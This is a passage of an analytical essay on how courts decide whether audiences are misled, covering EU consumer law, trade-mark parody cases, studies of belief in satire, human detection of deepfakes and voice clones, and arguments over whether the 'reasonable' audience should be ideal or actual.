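European Union law lies between the American extremes. In the leading case, a German company, Gut Springenheide, sold eggs in packs labelled "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs" with a slip praising the hens' feed, although the six cereals made up only 60 percent of it. A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it should find out what shoppers actually expect, by survey if necessary, or apply an objective legal idea of a purchaser. It also asked what percentage of shoppers would be enough if actual expectations mattered.

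In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), the Court of Justice told national courts to ask what the wording on the pack would lead an average consumer to expect, and described this consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The Court had usually decided such cases without a poll and thought national courts could generally do the same. A national court that has particular difficulty may still commission one, but its own national law determines what percentage of misled consumers justifies a ban, so the same survey result could lead to different outcomes in two member states.

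The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 made this consumer part of general EU law and added a rule for vulnerable groups. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the court judges the practice from the perspective of that group's average member. The credulous consumers of 1944 therefore still have some protection, but only as members of such a group. The same provision preserves the ordinary advertising practice of making "exaggerated statements or statements which are not meant to be taken literally". This is perhaps the directive's most useful phrase for nonliteral content, though it doesn't specify who decides whether a statement was meant literally.

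Critics have long complained that the average consumer is more attentive than real people are. Behavioural economists say people have *bounded rationality*, meaning that they decide with limited time and attention and rely on mental shortcuts that lead to predictable mistakes. In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian court asked whether the law should assume the average consumer has these limits. A bank had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance in a way that led customers to think they couldn't have one without the other. Italy's competition authority fined the bank 4.7 million euros and wanted a seven-day gap between signing the two contracts.

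The Court of Justice kept the definition but loosened its application. It held that a reasonably observant consumer can still be subject to cognitive biases, and that national courts may take this into account. It also held that the average consumer is an objective standard and "not statistical". It is not enough that a bias might have had an effect. There must be proof that, in the specific circumstances, the practice was such as to distort materially the behaviour of a reasonably observant person. The Court mentioned that people who apply for loans usually need money, that the contracts were complicated, and that the applicants had little time.

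Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update with a rather high threshold, and expect national courts to apply it differently. They note that the Court did not adopt some scholars' proposal to treat vulnerability as a condition everyone shares at times, particularly online, rather than as the special status of a few groups. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on a European consumer law blog, goes further and argues that better data on behaviour could never settle the question, because a judge who defines the average consumer is deciding how much protection people ought to have. The Texas court was largely making the same kind of decision when it said that its reader was no dullard, although the European judges assume a less capable reader.

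### Parodies of brands

Buyers use trade marks to identify who is responsible for a product. Under the Lanham Act, the main US trade mark statute, an owner can stop others from using a similar mark if the use is likely to confuse people about who is responsible. This misunderstanding is narrower than the kind that matters in defamation. Someone may see that a T-shirt is a joke and still be confused in the legal sense because she thinks the trade mark owner approved it.

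Franklyn Novak sold T-shirts protesting nuclear weapons. They offered "Nuclear Holocaust Insurance" from "Mutant of Omaha" and showed an emaciated head in a feathered headdress, like the one in the logo of the insurer Mutual of Omaha. In *Mutual of Omaha Insurance Co. v. Novak* (1987), the Eighth Circuit upheld an injunction against him. The insurer's survey had found that about 10 percent of all those questioned thought the company approved of the shirts. The court said the injunction did not bar editorial parody in a book, magazine or film.

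The Eighth Circuit considered another parody in *Anheuser-Busch v. Balducci Publications* (1994). The humor magazine *Snicker* had printed a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily" on its back cover, using the real beer's labels to comment on water pollution. In the brewer's survey, only 6 percent of respondents thought the page was a real Anheuser-Busch advertisement, but 58 percent thought the publisher needed permission to use the Michelob name. The trial judge had ruled for the magazine, but the Eighth Circuit reversed the decision.

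The 6 percent were mistaken about the page itself, while the 58 percent were expressing a belief about trade mark law. Many of these beer drinkers may simply have assumed that nobody can use a famous brand without permission. If courts count such answers as confusion, brand owners' rights will grow because the public overestimates them.

Justice Sotomayor raised this problem, among others, in the most important of the cases. VIP Products makes a squeaky dog toy shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. The toy is labelled "Bad Spaniels", with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet" in place of "Old No. 7", and has a hangtag stating that it is not affiliated with the distillery. In 2018 Judge Stephen McNamee found that the toy was likely to confuse consumers, largely because a survey found that 29 percent of potential buyers were confused. An appeals court then held that the toy was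 humorous expression and so qualified for a First Amendment test that ends most such claims before anyone measures confusion.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court in *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023). Justice Kagan wrote that the special test does not apply when a parodist uses the borrowed mark to brand its own goods. The parody still matters because it affects whether anyone will be confused. A parody has to recall the original but contrast with it clearly enough for the ridicule to come through. Confusion is then unlikely, because companies seldom mock their own products. Viewers of the Harris video could have reasoned the same way.

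Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Alito, agreed but told lower courts to treat surveys in parody cases "with particular caution", according to Jenner & Block's *Unpacking the Supreme Court's Decision in Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC*. The legal news site Law & Crime reported her reasoning that many consumers misunderstand whether a manufacturer needs permission to use a mark, and that a company could have a survey "cleverly designed" to produce results that would silence a great many parodies.

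The case went back to Judge McNamee, who in January 2025 found that the same toy was not likely to cause confusion. As the law firm Venable explained in *Out of the Doghouse?* (2025), he now thought the toy did not infringe because it was a "successful" parody. He still banned it for *dilution by tarnishment*, a claim that protects a famous mark's reputation even if nobody is confused. He thought the toy linked the whiskey with dog excrement.

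The ban lasted until August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit lifted it in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties* and ordered judgment for VIP. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules that Dilution Is Mark by Mark, Not by the Bottle*, Jack Daniel's expert had testified that people feel disgust when they associate food or drink with excrement. He had no evidence that this toy made anybody feel disgust about Jack Daniel's, and he had not considered that people who see an obvious joke are less likely to hold it against the brand. By then, courts had asked separately whether the public would get the joke and whether it would do harm anyway, and wanted evidence about this toy and its buyers on both questions.

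### What a control group removes

A raw survey percentage includes people who would have given the same answer about almost anything. Some guess, some misread the question, and some assume that a large company is behind every product. To correct for these answers, a survey designer shows the disputed item to one group and a *control* to another. The control should resemble the disputed item as closely as possible but lack the feature the trade mark owner objects to. Net confusion is the first group's percentage minus the second's. If 29 percent of people shown a copycat bottle name the famous distiller, and 9 percent of those shown a plain bottle-shaped toy do so, net confusion is 20 percent.

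The choice of control can decide the case. A control that keeps too much of the famous design also confuses people, which shrinks the net figure. If the control leaves out too much, the figure grows because the subtraction no longer removes people who were guessing. The court in *Firestone* mentioned no control group, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 15.3 percent would have read a promise of perfect safety into any tire advertisement.

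### Twelve percent of 200,000

Suppose a comedy site generates a spoof advertisement, with a real coffee chain's logo, in which the chain boasts of reheating yesterday's coffee. If 200,000 people see it and 12 percent think it is real, it has misled 24,000 people.

If the chain sues for defamation, the judge decides from the advertisement and its setting whether a reasonable viewer could take it as stating facts. If the boast is absurd enough and the site well known for jokes, the claim fails and the 24,000 make no difference, as in the Texas case. If the judge finds the meaning doubtful, the figure might help to show fault, particularly if the site knew about the confusion and did nothing.

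The FTC has no case against the comedy site, because the site sells no coffee. If a rival chain had made the spoof and run it to win customers, the FTC could reasonably call the 24,000 a significant minority. Their 12 percent share falls between the 15.3 percent that the court accepted in *Firestone* and the 10 percent it mentioned in passing. A claim that coffee is stale is also clearly material to somebody choosing where to buy it. A faint "parody" label in the corner probably wouldn't protect the rival from liability.

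A trade mark court would want a control group. Suppose the survey firm shows a second group the same spoof with an invented chain's name and logo, and 5 percent think a real coffee company ran it. Net confusion is then 7 percent, or 14,000 people. American courts tend to treat net figures from about 15 percent upward as useful support for the owner and figures under 10 percent as evidence against confusion, so the chain would probably lose on this point. With 400 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points, so the true net figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 11 percent.

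The usual explanation for these differences is that political and artistic speech gets more protection than commercial speech. The US Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. It has reasoned that sellers can check facts about their own products more easily than reporters can check the news, and that the profit motive makes advertising less likely to disappear under regulation. Satirists might stop writing if they were liable whenever a significant minority of readers misunderstood them. The FTC follows the same distinction and limited its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, which covers advertising disguised as something else, to commercial speech. A publication sold for profit can still be protected, as *Hustler* was for its Falwell parody.

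This explains why the law tolerates more error in one setting than in another, but it doesn't show that people read satire more carefully than advertisements. The 24,000 viewers are the same in each setting. The boundary is also hard to find in practice. Novak's T-shirt was a political protest that he sold as clothing, and Balducci's magazine page was an editorial joke printed on the back cover, where readers expect a real advertisement.

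## How often real audiences mistake satire and generated media for fact

The example in which 12 percent of people believed the coffee spoof was invented. Researchers have collected real figures, but seldom on the exact question a court or regulator would ask. The best evidence on satire comes from surveys of belief in particular false claims, while the best evidence on generated media comes from experiments in which people sort real clips from synthetic ones. Either method can overstate or understate how often audiences are fooled.

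### Belief in claims from The Onion and The Babylon Bee

In July 2019 the fact-checking site Snopes debunked a Babylon Bee story, and the conservative columnist David French objected that it was "obvious satire. Obvious." Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, collected data that year on how obvious such stories were. Every two weeks for six months, they rewrote ten false political stories that were spreading widely online as plain statements and asked more than 800 Americans to rate each one on a four-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

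*Too many people think satirical news is real*, the researchers' summary in Ohio State News, reports that eight of the 23 claims from the Babylon Bee were each called definitely true by at least 15 percent of Republicans. Democrats were more often fooled by the nine claims from *The Onion*. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, a White House counselor, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

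*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) gives a fuller analysis, based on the 480 Democrats and Republicans who answered enough of the questions. It covers 48 claims from satirical sites and 72 from other misleading sources. On average, 7 percent called a satirical claim definitely true, against 9 percent for the other falsehoods. The most widely believed satirical claim reached about 16 percent, and the most widely believed of the others about 20 percent. Democrats and Republicans differed widely on some claims, including three of the satirical ones.

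| Claim, shortened | Source | Democrats answering "definitely true" | Republicans answering "definitely true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilhan Omar, a Democratic representative, said that being Jewish is an inherently hostile act | The Babylon Bee | 6.9% | 20.2% |
| A 12-year-old abuse victim in Alabama said she was too busy to be a mother | The Onion | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| An Alabama senator proposed compulsory vasectomies for unmarried men | Alternatively Facts | 7.4% | 5.9% |

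The 2019 summary described these results as members of both parties failing "to recognize that The Babylon Bee is satire". The survey can't support that, because it didn't show participants the Bee's articles, only a bare sentence with no source, picture or joke. A Republican who marked the Omar claim as true may have read the Bee's article literally, heard the claim from a friend who had, or never come across it and thought it sounded like Omar. The 2023 paper is more careful and describes its results as belief in claims, not recognition of satire. It also concedes that rewriting the headlines without humor may have made the claims more plausible. On the other hand, the published shares leave out people who thought a claim was probably true.

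People sometimes endorse a claim in a survey because it is good for their party, not because they believe it, which political scientists call *expressive responding*. The Ohio State team could estimate how often this happens from a separate survey after the 2020 election, which included falsehoods they had made up, so nobody could have met them before. Between 2 and 5 percent of participants, 4 percent on average, still called them definitely true. Subtracting those 4 points, much as a trade mark survey subtracts the result from its control group, leaves about 3 percent for the average satirical claim and about 16 percent for Republicans on the Omar claim. These figures are rough, since the made-up claims came from a different year and may not have flattered either party as much as the Omar story flattered Republicans.

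The Omar claim is also not typical. People generally believed ordinary falsehoods more readily if the claims favored their own party. But participants were better at rejecting satirical claims that helped their side than neutral ones, perhaps because people find jokes about their opponents funnier and so recognize them as jokes. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was also smaller for satire.

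In the survey, the more likes, shares and comments a story had received on Facebook, the more people believed its claim, and this link was stronger for satire. Participants usually tended to disbelieve satirical claims, but that tendency disappeared at around 50,000 Facebook interactions. Popularity may make a claim familiar and therefore believable, or people may share satire more when it sounds plausible. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the satire that spreads most widely is the kind readers are most likely to believe.

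### Seeing the joke but not its target

A person can know that a comedian is joking and still misunderstand him. From 2005 to 2014 Stephen Colbert played a pompous right-wing pundit on television and almost never broke character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 undergraduates a three-minute clip of him interviewing Amy Goodman, host of the left-leaning news program *Democracy Now!* In the clip, he insisted that conservatives were right and liberals wrong.

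Conservative and liberal students found Colbert equally funny, but the more conservative students were, the more likely they were to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said about liberals. The differences were moderate. "Very conservative" students rated their agreement that Colbert was himself socially conservative about 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale than "very liberal" students did. Unfamiliarity with the show can't explain the differences, since about 95 percent of the students had watched it at least sometimes. However, all of them came from one university and saw a single clip of a performer whose intent was unusually hard to judge.

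In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre said that conservative viewers understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative but thought his real targets were liberals. She was correcting journalists who had reported that conservatives missed the joke. A defamation judge would say these viewers passed the reasonable-audience test, because they did not take the performance literally. They differed from other viewers over what Colbert meant by it. Kohls's audience could likewise disagree about what the advertisement meant while knowing that Harris never recorded it.

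Sometimes even the performer's sincerity is in doubt. After Colbert mocked an advertisement against gay marriage, the president of the group behind it wrote, perhaps jokingly, that Colbert was a double agent, "pretending to pretend to be a conservative".

Poe's law, an internet adage, holds that without a blatant sign of humor, someone will mistake a parody of extreme views for the real thing. It originally concerned creationism. In a 2005 argument on a Christian forum, one user told another that it was a good thing he had added a winking face, or people might have thought he was serious. Nathan Poe replied that without a smiley or some other blatant sign of humor, nobody could parody a creationist without someone taking the parody seriously.

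Poe's law is an adage that is nearly impossible to refute, because a single mistaken reader is enough to confirm it. The Supreme Court of Texas has likewise called some misreading of satire inevitable. But a regulator who asks whether a significant minority was misled needs a rate, and Poe's law doesn't provide one. It is more useful for predicting where mistakes will be common, which is wherever sincere people already say things as extreme as the parody. Poulsen and colleagues suggest that this is increasingly true of American politics, so absurdity is a weaker sign of satire than it used to be.

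### A panic that grew in the telling

Anecdotes about fooled audiences don't show how often people are fooled, as the most famous case illustrates. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, in which mock news bulletins describe a Martian landing in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers reported panic across the country. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, estimated in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) that six million people had heard the program and that at least a million had been frightened or disturbed.

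Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow challenged this account in "The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic" (*Slate*, 2013). A ratings service had telephoned about 5,000 households that evening, and only 2 percent said they were listening to the play. Cantril relied on a poll taken weeks later, after the headlines, and he grouped "disturbed" or "excited" listeners with frightened ones. Newspapers were also losing advertising to radio, which gave them a motive to portray it as dangerous. Some listeners were terrified, as A. Brad Schwartz found when he read their letters for *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), but there was no mass panic.

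Some comments under Musk's post treated the Harris video as real. Like the frightened phone calls prompted by the 1938 War of the Worlds broadcast, they show that some people were fooled, but nobody knows how many others recognized the parody and didn't comment.

### Early tests of deepfake detection

Experiments on generated media usually measure how often participants can tell whether a person recorded a clip or a machine made it, rather than how often they mistake its content for fact. A viewer can identify a voice as synthetic and still believe that the words are a fair report of what a politician said.

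*Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes the best-known early result, from an experiment by Andrew Lewis and colleagues. The researchers showed 1,093 UK residents a minute of genuine interview with the actor Tom Cruise, followed by five short videos of him. Of those who saw only authentic videos, 34 percent reported something unusual, compared with 33 percent of those who saw a set containing one deepfake and received no warning. The researchers told a third group in advance that at least one video was a deepfake and asked them to pick it out, but only 21.6 percent succeeded.

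Among warned viewers who chose exactly one of the five videos, 39 percent correctly identified the deepfake, nearly double the 20 percent expected from guessing. The warned group as a whole seems to have been guessing only when compared with that same 20 percent, which is the wrong baseline because participants could choose several videos. The unwarned group is probably a better guide to everyday viewing, where people aren't told to expect a fake. Because the experiment used only one deepfake, its results can't be separated from the quality of that fake.

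American viewers did much better in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 501 people judged speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half real and half fabricated, and were told after each answer whether they were right. Participants relied more on how the words were spoken than on what was said. They were right 57 percent of the time from a transcript, 64 percent from silent video, 81 percent from sound alone, and 86 percent from video with sound, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

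The same team then made better deepfakes. Viewers identified 83 percent of them when an actor had imitated the president's voice, but only 72 percent when software had cloned it. They also identified 83 percent of the fakes in a separate set of political deepfakes that included satirical speeches. That set is about the closest this research comes to a video like Kohls's. In these tests, the researchers asked people directly to look for fakes.

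### Current video, image and voice generators

These results cover software from 2023 or earlier. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They made clips of one person speaking, as in a video blog, a press briefing or a studio interview, and matched each to a real recording. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. Half the clips they saw were fake, but nobody told them the proportion.

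The volunteers correctly identified 52.6 percent of the new generated clips, compared with about 70 to 75 percent of clips from two collections made with older methods. The 52.6 percent result is clearly better than guessing, although Shykula and colleagues call it "barely above chance". Their description assumes that people who can't tell the difference would call half of all clips fake. These volunteers called only 24 percent of the real clips fake, so if they had seen no difference, they would have called about 24 percent of the generated clips fake too, less than half the actual rate. Averaging their accuracy on generated clips (52.6 percent) and real clips (76.0 percent) gives 64.3 percent, still well short of reliable.

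Detection also varied by generator. Volunteers caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, and just under half of those from Veo 3.1. They identified as fake only 25 percent of the clips that the open-source model LTX 2.3 had built from the first frame of a real video, almost the same share as for genuine footage. The volunteers might have done better with sound, as Groh's results suggest, or worse if current voice clones are as convincing as the images.

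Runway, which sells video generators, tested its own Gen-4.5 model on 1,043 people. Each judged ten real and ten generated videos, and overall accuracy was 57.1 percent. The company emphasized that more than 90 percent of participants could not reliably tell the difference, meaning they scored below 15 out of 20. That threshold is demanding, since a viewer who judges 65 percent of such clips correctly on average would reach it only about a quarter of the time. About 2 percent of people guessing at random would reach it, compared with the 9.5 percent of participants who did.

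Studies of still images disagree much more, mostly because of how researchers choose the pictures. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 users on 120 deliberately difficult images, with fakes made in Midjourney, and they averaged 54 percent accuracy. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025, and 1,664 people averaged 85.2 percent. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), a reanalysis of the portrait data, puts accuracy at about 85 percent for both real photographs and AI portraits, so participants were not scoring well by calling everything AI. Pavão's title is true of the images in that study, but the share of pictures online that are as hard is unknown.

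Results between these extremes are common. In a benchmark from *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people correctly judged whether images were real or AI-generated 69 percent of the time for everyday scenes and 60 percent for a more specialized set. They recognized real photographs about 80 percent of the time in both, so nearly all of the difference came from AI images they took for real. Individuals also vary a great deal. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), 34 percent of 15,205 participants got at least nine of their first ten images right, which only about 1 percent would manage by guessing.

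Voice matters most for the Harris video because Kohls changed little else in it. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. Farid had predicted that most people would not believe they were hearing Harris. His own data suggest that if they did not, the sound of the voice was probably not the reason.

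Other researchers have found similar results for voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that detection accuracy was between 60 and 80 percent in most earlier experiments and far lower in some. In one, participants correctly recognized a clone of a professor they knew in only 37 percent of cases, so knowing the speaker is not a dependable defense. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports that clones don't yet sound more human than real people, although some AI-generated faces do look more human than real ones.

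*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly low figure. Its 22 listeners heard the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes, half spoken by people and half by software, and told human from synthetic voices correctly 37.5 percent of the time. A score so far below 50 percent suggests that they relied on misleading cues. But the experiment used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one stiff-sounding human speaker could have lowered the score considerably.

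### Who makes more mistakes, and what they look for

Age makes the largest difference in the portrait study. Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. At those rates, a 65-year-old would score about 24 points below a 25-year-old on a phone and about 9 points below on a computer. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points below men, and the gap was about 8 points among those in their fifties. Younger men and women did about equally well. Few older people took the test on a computer, so the comparison between devices is less certain for them.

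People who said they were good at spotting AI images scored higher, which counts against the common view that confidence in this area is worthless. That view may be true for voices, since Bhatti's listeners were often fairly confident when they were wrong. Reflective thinkers have a small advantage. In Groh's first experiment, scores were about 2 points higher for each correct answer on a three-question test of resisting the obvious but wrong answer. Listeners are also better at detecting voice clones in their own native language.

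Under the European rule on vulnerable consumers, a trader who aims realistic fakes at phone users in their sixties could hardly rely on the 85 percent average.

Participants gave fairly consistent descriptions of what they looked for. In the portrait data, 69 percent mentioned a painting-like appearance, 65 percent texture and 43 percent the eyes. Among phone users, Kim and Kim found that only texture, a painted look and intuition were associated with higher scores after controlling for age, sex and the other strategies, and even texture added only 4 points. People who heard the scam calls listened for pauses, "ums" and emotion, but Bhatti's team had scripted the same hesitations for both the human and machine voices.

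In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded where 40 people looked while watching short scenes without human faces, half of them real and half made with Veo 3.1. When asked to decide which were fake, the viewers were right 66.4 percent of the time. In one generated clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while elsewhere in the picture one stick turns into two. Viewers asked only to describe what happened mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for fakes spread their attention more widely and looked more at the stick. In another clip, a tennis ball slowly changes from green to brown, and the people who missed the fake had mostly been looking elsewhere.

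People scrolling through a feed have their attention on other things, which makes it hard for them to watch more suspiciously, as a defender of the audience-burden view might ask. Experiments that ask people to find fakes therefore probably overstate how often viewers notice one unprompted, as the British experiment's unwarned group suggests. These experiments may also understate recognition, because they remove almost all the cues that judges rely on in satire cases. Participants see no account name, comments or earlier jokes by the same author, and they cannot look for the original. The Poulsen survey removed the same cues from satirical text. Nobody has yet measured, in a large and representative audience, how often people misread generated satire where its maker posted it and how often they misread a repost without that context.

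### Doubting what is real

Viewers who become more suspicious also reject more genuine footage. In the large image experiment, participants at first called 63 percent of pictures fake, but this bias shrank after a few images. Most listeners mistook five of Bhatti's eight human recordings for AI.

Politicians can exploit such doubts to gain a *liar's dividend*, the advantage a guilty person gets by dismissing real evidence as fabricated. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two little-known American politicians slurring through a speech. Half then read an apology from the politician, and half read a statement falsely calling the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, the false claim raised the average rating from 4.1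 to 5.2 for one politician and from 3.3 to 4.1 for the other. Participants also thought the politicians who lied were better leaders than those who apologized.

Earlier American experiments found that such lies mostly did not work against video, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Unlike the Americans, the German participants did not know the politicians and had no other footage for comparison. Many were unsure about the first politician's video even after reading his apology for it.

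## Should the reasonable audience be ideal or actual?

The word "reasonable" allows courts to apply either of two standards. A court applying a *normative standard* asks how an audience ought to understand a publication, while a court applying a *descriptive standard* asks how an audience does understand it, or predictably will. Figures on how often people misread satire matter only under the descriptive standard. Judges in satire cases have mostly declined to ask how real people understand a publication, while judges in advertising cases routinely do.

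### The case for a rational audience

Lidsky (2010), in *Nobody's Fools*, defends the normative standard in American free-speech law. She defends it only for core speech, which covers politics and public affairs and, on most accounts, literature, art, history and science. Advertising falls outside it. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. A democracy is legitimate because its citizens choose how it governs them, and that makes sense only if they can generally judge the truth and credibility of what they hear.
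2. If the law assumes that they can't, officials gain a reason to decide what the public may hear.
3. Officials have interests of their own and the same mental shortcuts as everybody else, so they will often use that power badly.
4. Courts should therefore assume an audience that can assess core speech, even where the assumption is partly false.

The conclusion does not depend on people actually being rational. Lidsky accepts that cognitive psychology has disproved the assumption that they are in some everyday settings, and calls the rational audience "a flawed but worthy ideal". She also concedes that her reasoning is circular, because it assumes the capable citizens that free speech is supposed to help produce.

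Lidsky bases her distrust of officials on history. Southern states once required literacy tests, supposedly to ensure that people voted intelligently, and white officials used them to keep Black citizens from voting. The Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's test in 1898 and still accepted the reasoning behind such tests in 1959. Lidsky claims only that a belief in rational voters would have deprived racist officials of a respectable excuse, not that it would have prevented this.

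She adds that speakers who had to allow for the least sophisticated listener would simplify everything they said. She also argues that a high standard encourages people to meet it, much as negligence law holds everyone to the care of a reasonable person, including those who find that hard.

The comparison with negligence is weaker than it looks, because the rule is supposed to educate careless readers but gives them no reason to improve. A careless driver has to pay for the damage he does, but a careless reader who believes a spoof about a Texas judge owes nothing, and the judge gets the angry letters.

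The first step is also harder to apply to generated media. Lidsky was writing about people weighing claims and arguments, but recognizing a cloned voice depends more on hearing than on reasoning. Virginia Woolf wrote that photographs are not arguments but "statements of fact addressed to the eye". A citizen who reasons very well may still be unable to hear that a voice is generated. It is fairer to expect her to ask who posted the clip and whether its content makes sense.

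### Predicting the audience instead

Han (2014), in *The mechanics of First Amendment audience analysis*, argues by analogy with tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that courts should estimate how likely the targeted audience is to take speech in a harmful way. Speech usually does harm through what listeners think or do after hearing it, so a court has to decide whether their reaction breaks the causal chain between the speaker and the harm. Tort law handles similar problems by asking what the defendant could foresee. Other people's careless or even criminal reactions do not excuse him if he could foresee them, and neither do odd reactions if he knew or should have known to expect them.

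Han agrees with Lidsky that free-speech theory assumes a mostly rational public. He thinks this assumption explains why political speech is valuable but gives courts no reason to measure harm as if only rational people could suffer it. He also rejects a rule based on the least sophisticated listener, because it is not enough that somebody might take a statement badly.

The tort analogy is also limited, because foreseeability connects a person to a harm without showing that he did anything wrong. Every satirist can foresee that some readers will miss the joke. Han deals with this by having courts weigh the foreseeable harm against the value of the speech. A judge who followed him could find that a spoof had misled thousands of people and still protect it, but would have to acknowledge the harm openly.

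Judges already make predictions of this kind, usually without evidence. Lidsky's example is a man convicted in California for wearing a jacket that said "Fuck the Draft" in a courthouse. When the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1971, it demanded evidence from the state that substantial numbers of people would react violently, but offered little evidence for its own view that reasonable people would not.

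Jones and Sun (2020) argue in *Freedom of the Press in Post-Truthism America* that the Court's audience differs widely from the real one. They find that the Court's press cases assume people seek the truth, process information rationally, and update their views when they meet contrary facts. They conclude that social science shows serious flaws in all three assumptions, because emotion, political identity and the need for shortcuts often drive what people believe.

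Yet Jones and Sun argue that if individuals are bad at finding the truth alone, the law has more reason to protect institutions that gather, check and explain facts for them. They do not conclude that the state should regulate the press more. This weakens the second step of Lidsky's argument, because a court can admit that audiences reason poorly without giving officials a reason to censor. Jones and Sun's argument does little to protect parody, though, because a parodist doesn't verify anything for the public, and neither does someone who reposts a clip with a laughing emoji.

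### What people mean by "reasonable"

Ordinary usage gives some support to both sides. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia 2018) reports three online experiments with 48, 59 and 217 participants. In the largest, separate groups estimated the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amount of something. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean estimates were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable delay, which was closer to the ideal.

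The pattern held for 11 of the 13 quantities in that experiment, including the time allowed for returning a product and the interest rate on a loan. By chance, about a third would have fallen in between. But when participants judged what was reasonable without any legal context, their answers followed the ideal so closely that adding the average improved the prediction only slightly. The "average" throughout is participants' estimate of what people do, which nobody checked against the facts.

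Jaeger (2021) puts more weight on common behavior. Across four experiments, laypeople's judgments of reasonableness depended on what other people do and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) reviews the newer evidence and still concludes that the ordinary notion combines what people do with what they should do.

None of Tobia's questions concerned how people interpret what they read or watch, so applying his result to satire takes some guesswork. He describes ways to build a mixed standard, which give different answers for a generated video. One way is to start with the ideal and adjust it to what people actually do. The ideal viewer watches to the end, reads the title, considers who posted the clip and studies it frame by frame for flaws. A court would drop the frame-by-frame study, which almost nobody does,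 and might keep the rest. The other way is to start with the average and raise it. The average viewer might watch five seconds with the sound off, and a court could raise the standard quite a long way from there without requiring her to read the title.

### What victims lose when courts ask how people should react

A defamation court has to decide what people take a publication to say and whether it makes them think less of the plaintiff. So far the dispute has concerned the first question. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* (Ross, 2026) is about the second, where judges also choose between what a community thinks and what it ought to think.

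In 1978, a Delaware court rejected a claim by a prisoner who alleged that a television station had put his life in danger by falsely calling him an FBI informant. The court held that being an informant does not lower anyone in the minds of right-thinking people. Several American courts have since rejected or narrowed claims over false statements that somebody is gay, reasoning that allowing such claims would validate prejudice.

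A pornographic deepfake falsely conveys that a woman posed for sexual images or took part in making them. A well-meaning court could reason that the image is not defamatory because nobody ought to think less of her for that. Ross tests this reasoning with a hypothetical based largely on a real Long Island case, in which a man posted fake nude images of former classmates with their names and addresses. She supposes that one of the women belongs to a conservative religious community and loses a job offer because of the pictures. The man, who set out to shame her, could then argue in his defense that nude photographs are not shameful. The woman would get neither compensation nor a public finding that he had wronged her, and he would escape liability because of the prejudice he had exploited.

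Ross doubts that a court endorses a prejudice by compensating its victim, since judges can say that they don't share it. Judges already have some discretion under the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which requires only that a statement would harm someone in the eyes of "a substantial and respectable minority" of the community. This test combines a factual question about the minority's size with a judgment about whether it is respectable. Kenneth Simons, a legal scholar whom Ross cites, would keep the test mostly descriptive and make an exception only where a remedy would conflict with an important public policy, such as the laws against discrimination.

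Ross is warning about what courts might do. Few victims have yet sued for defamation over pornographic deepfakes, and she cites no judge who has dismissed such a suit on this ground.

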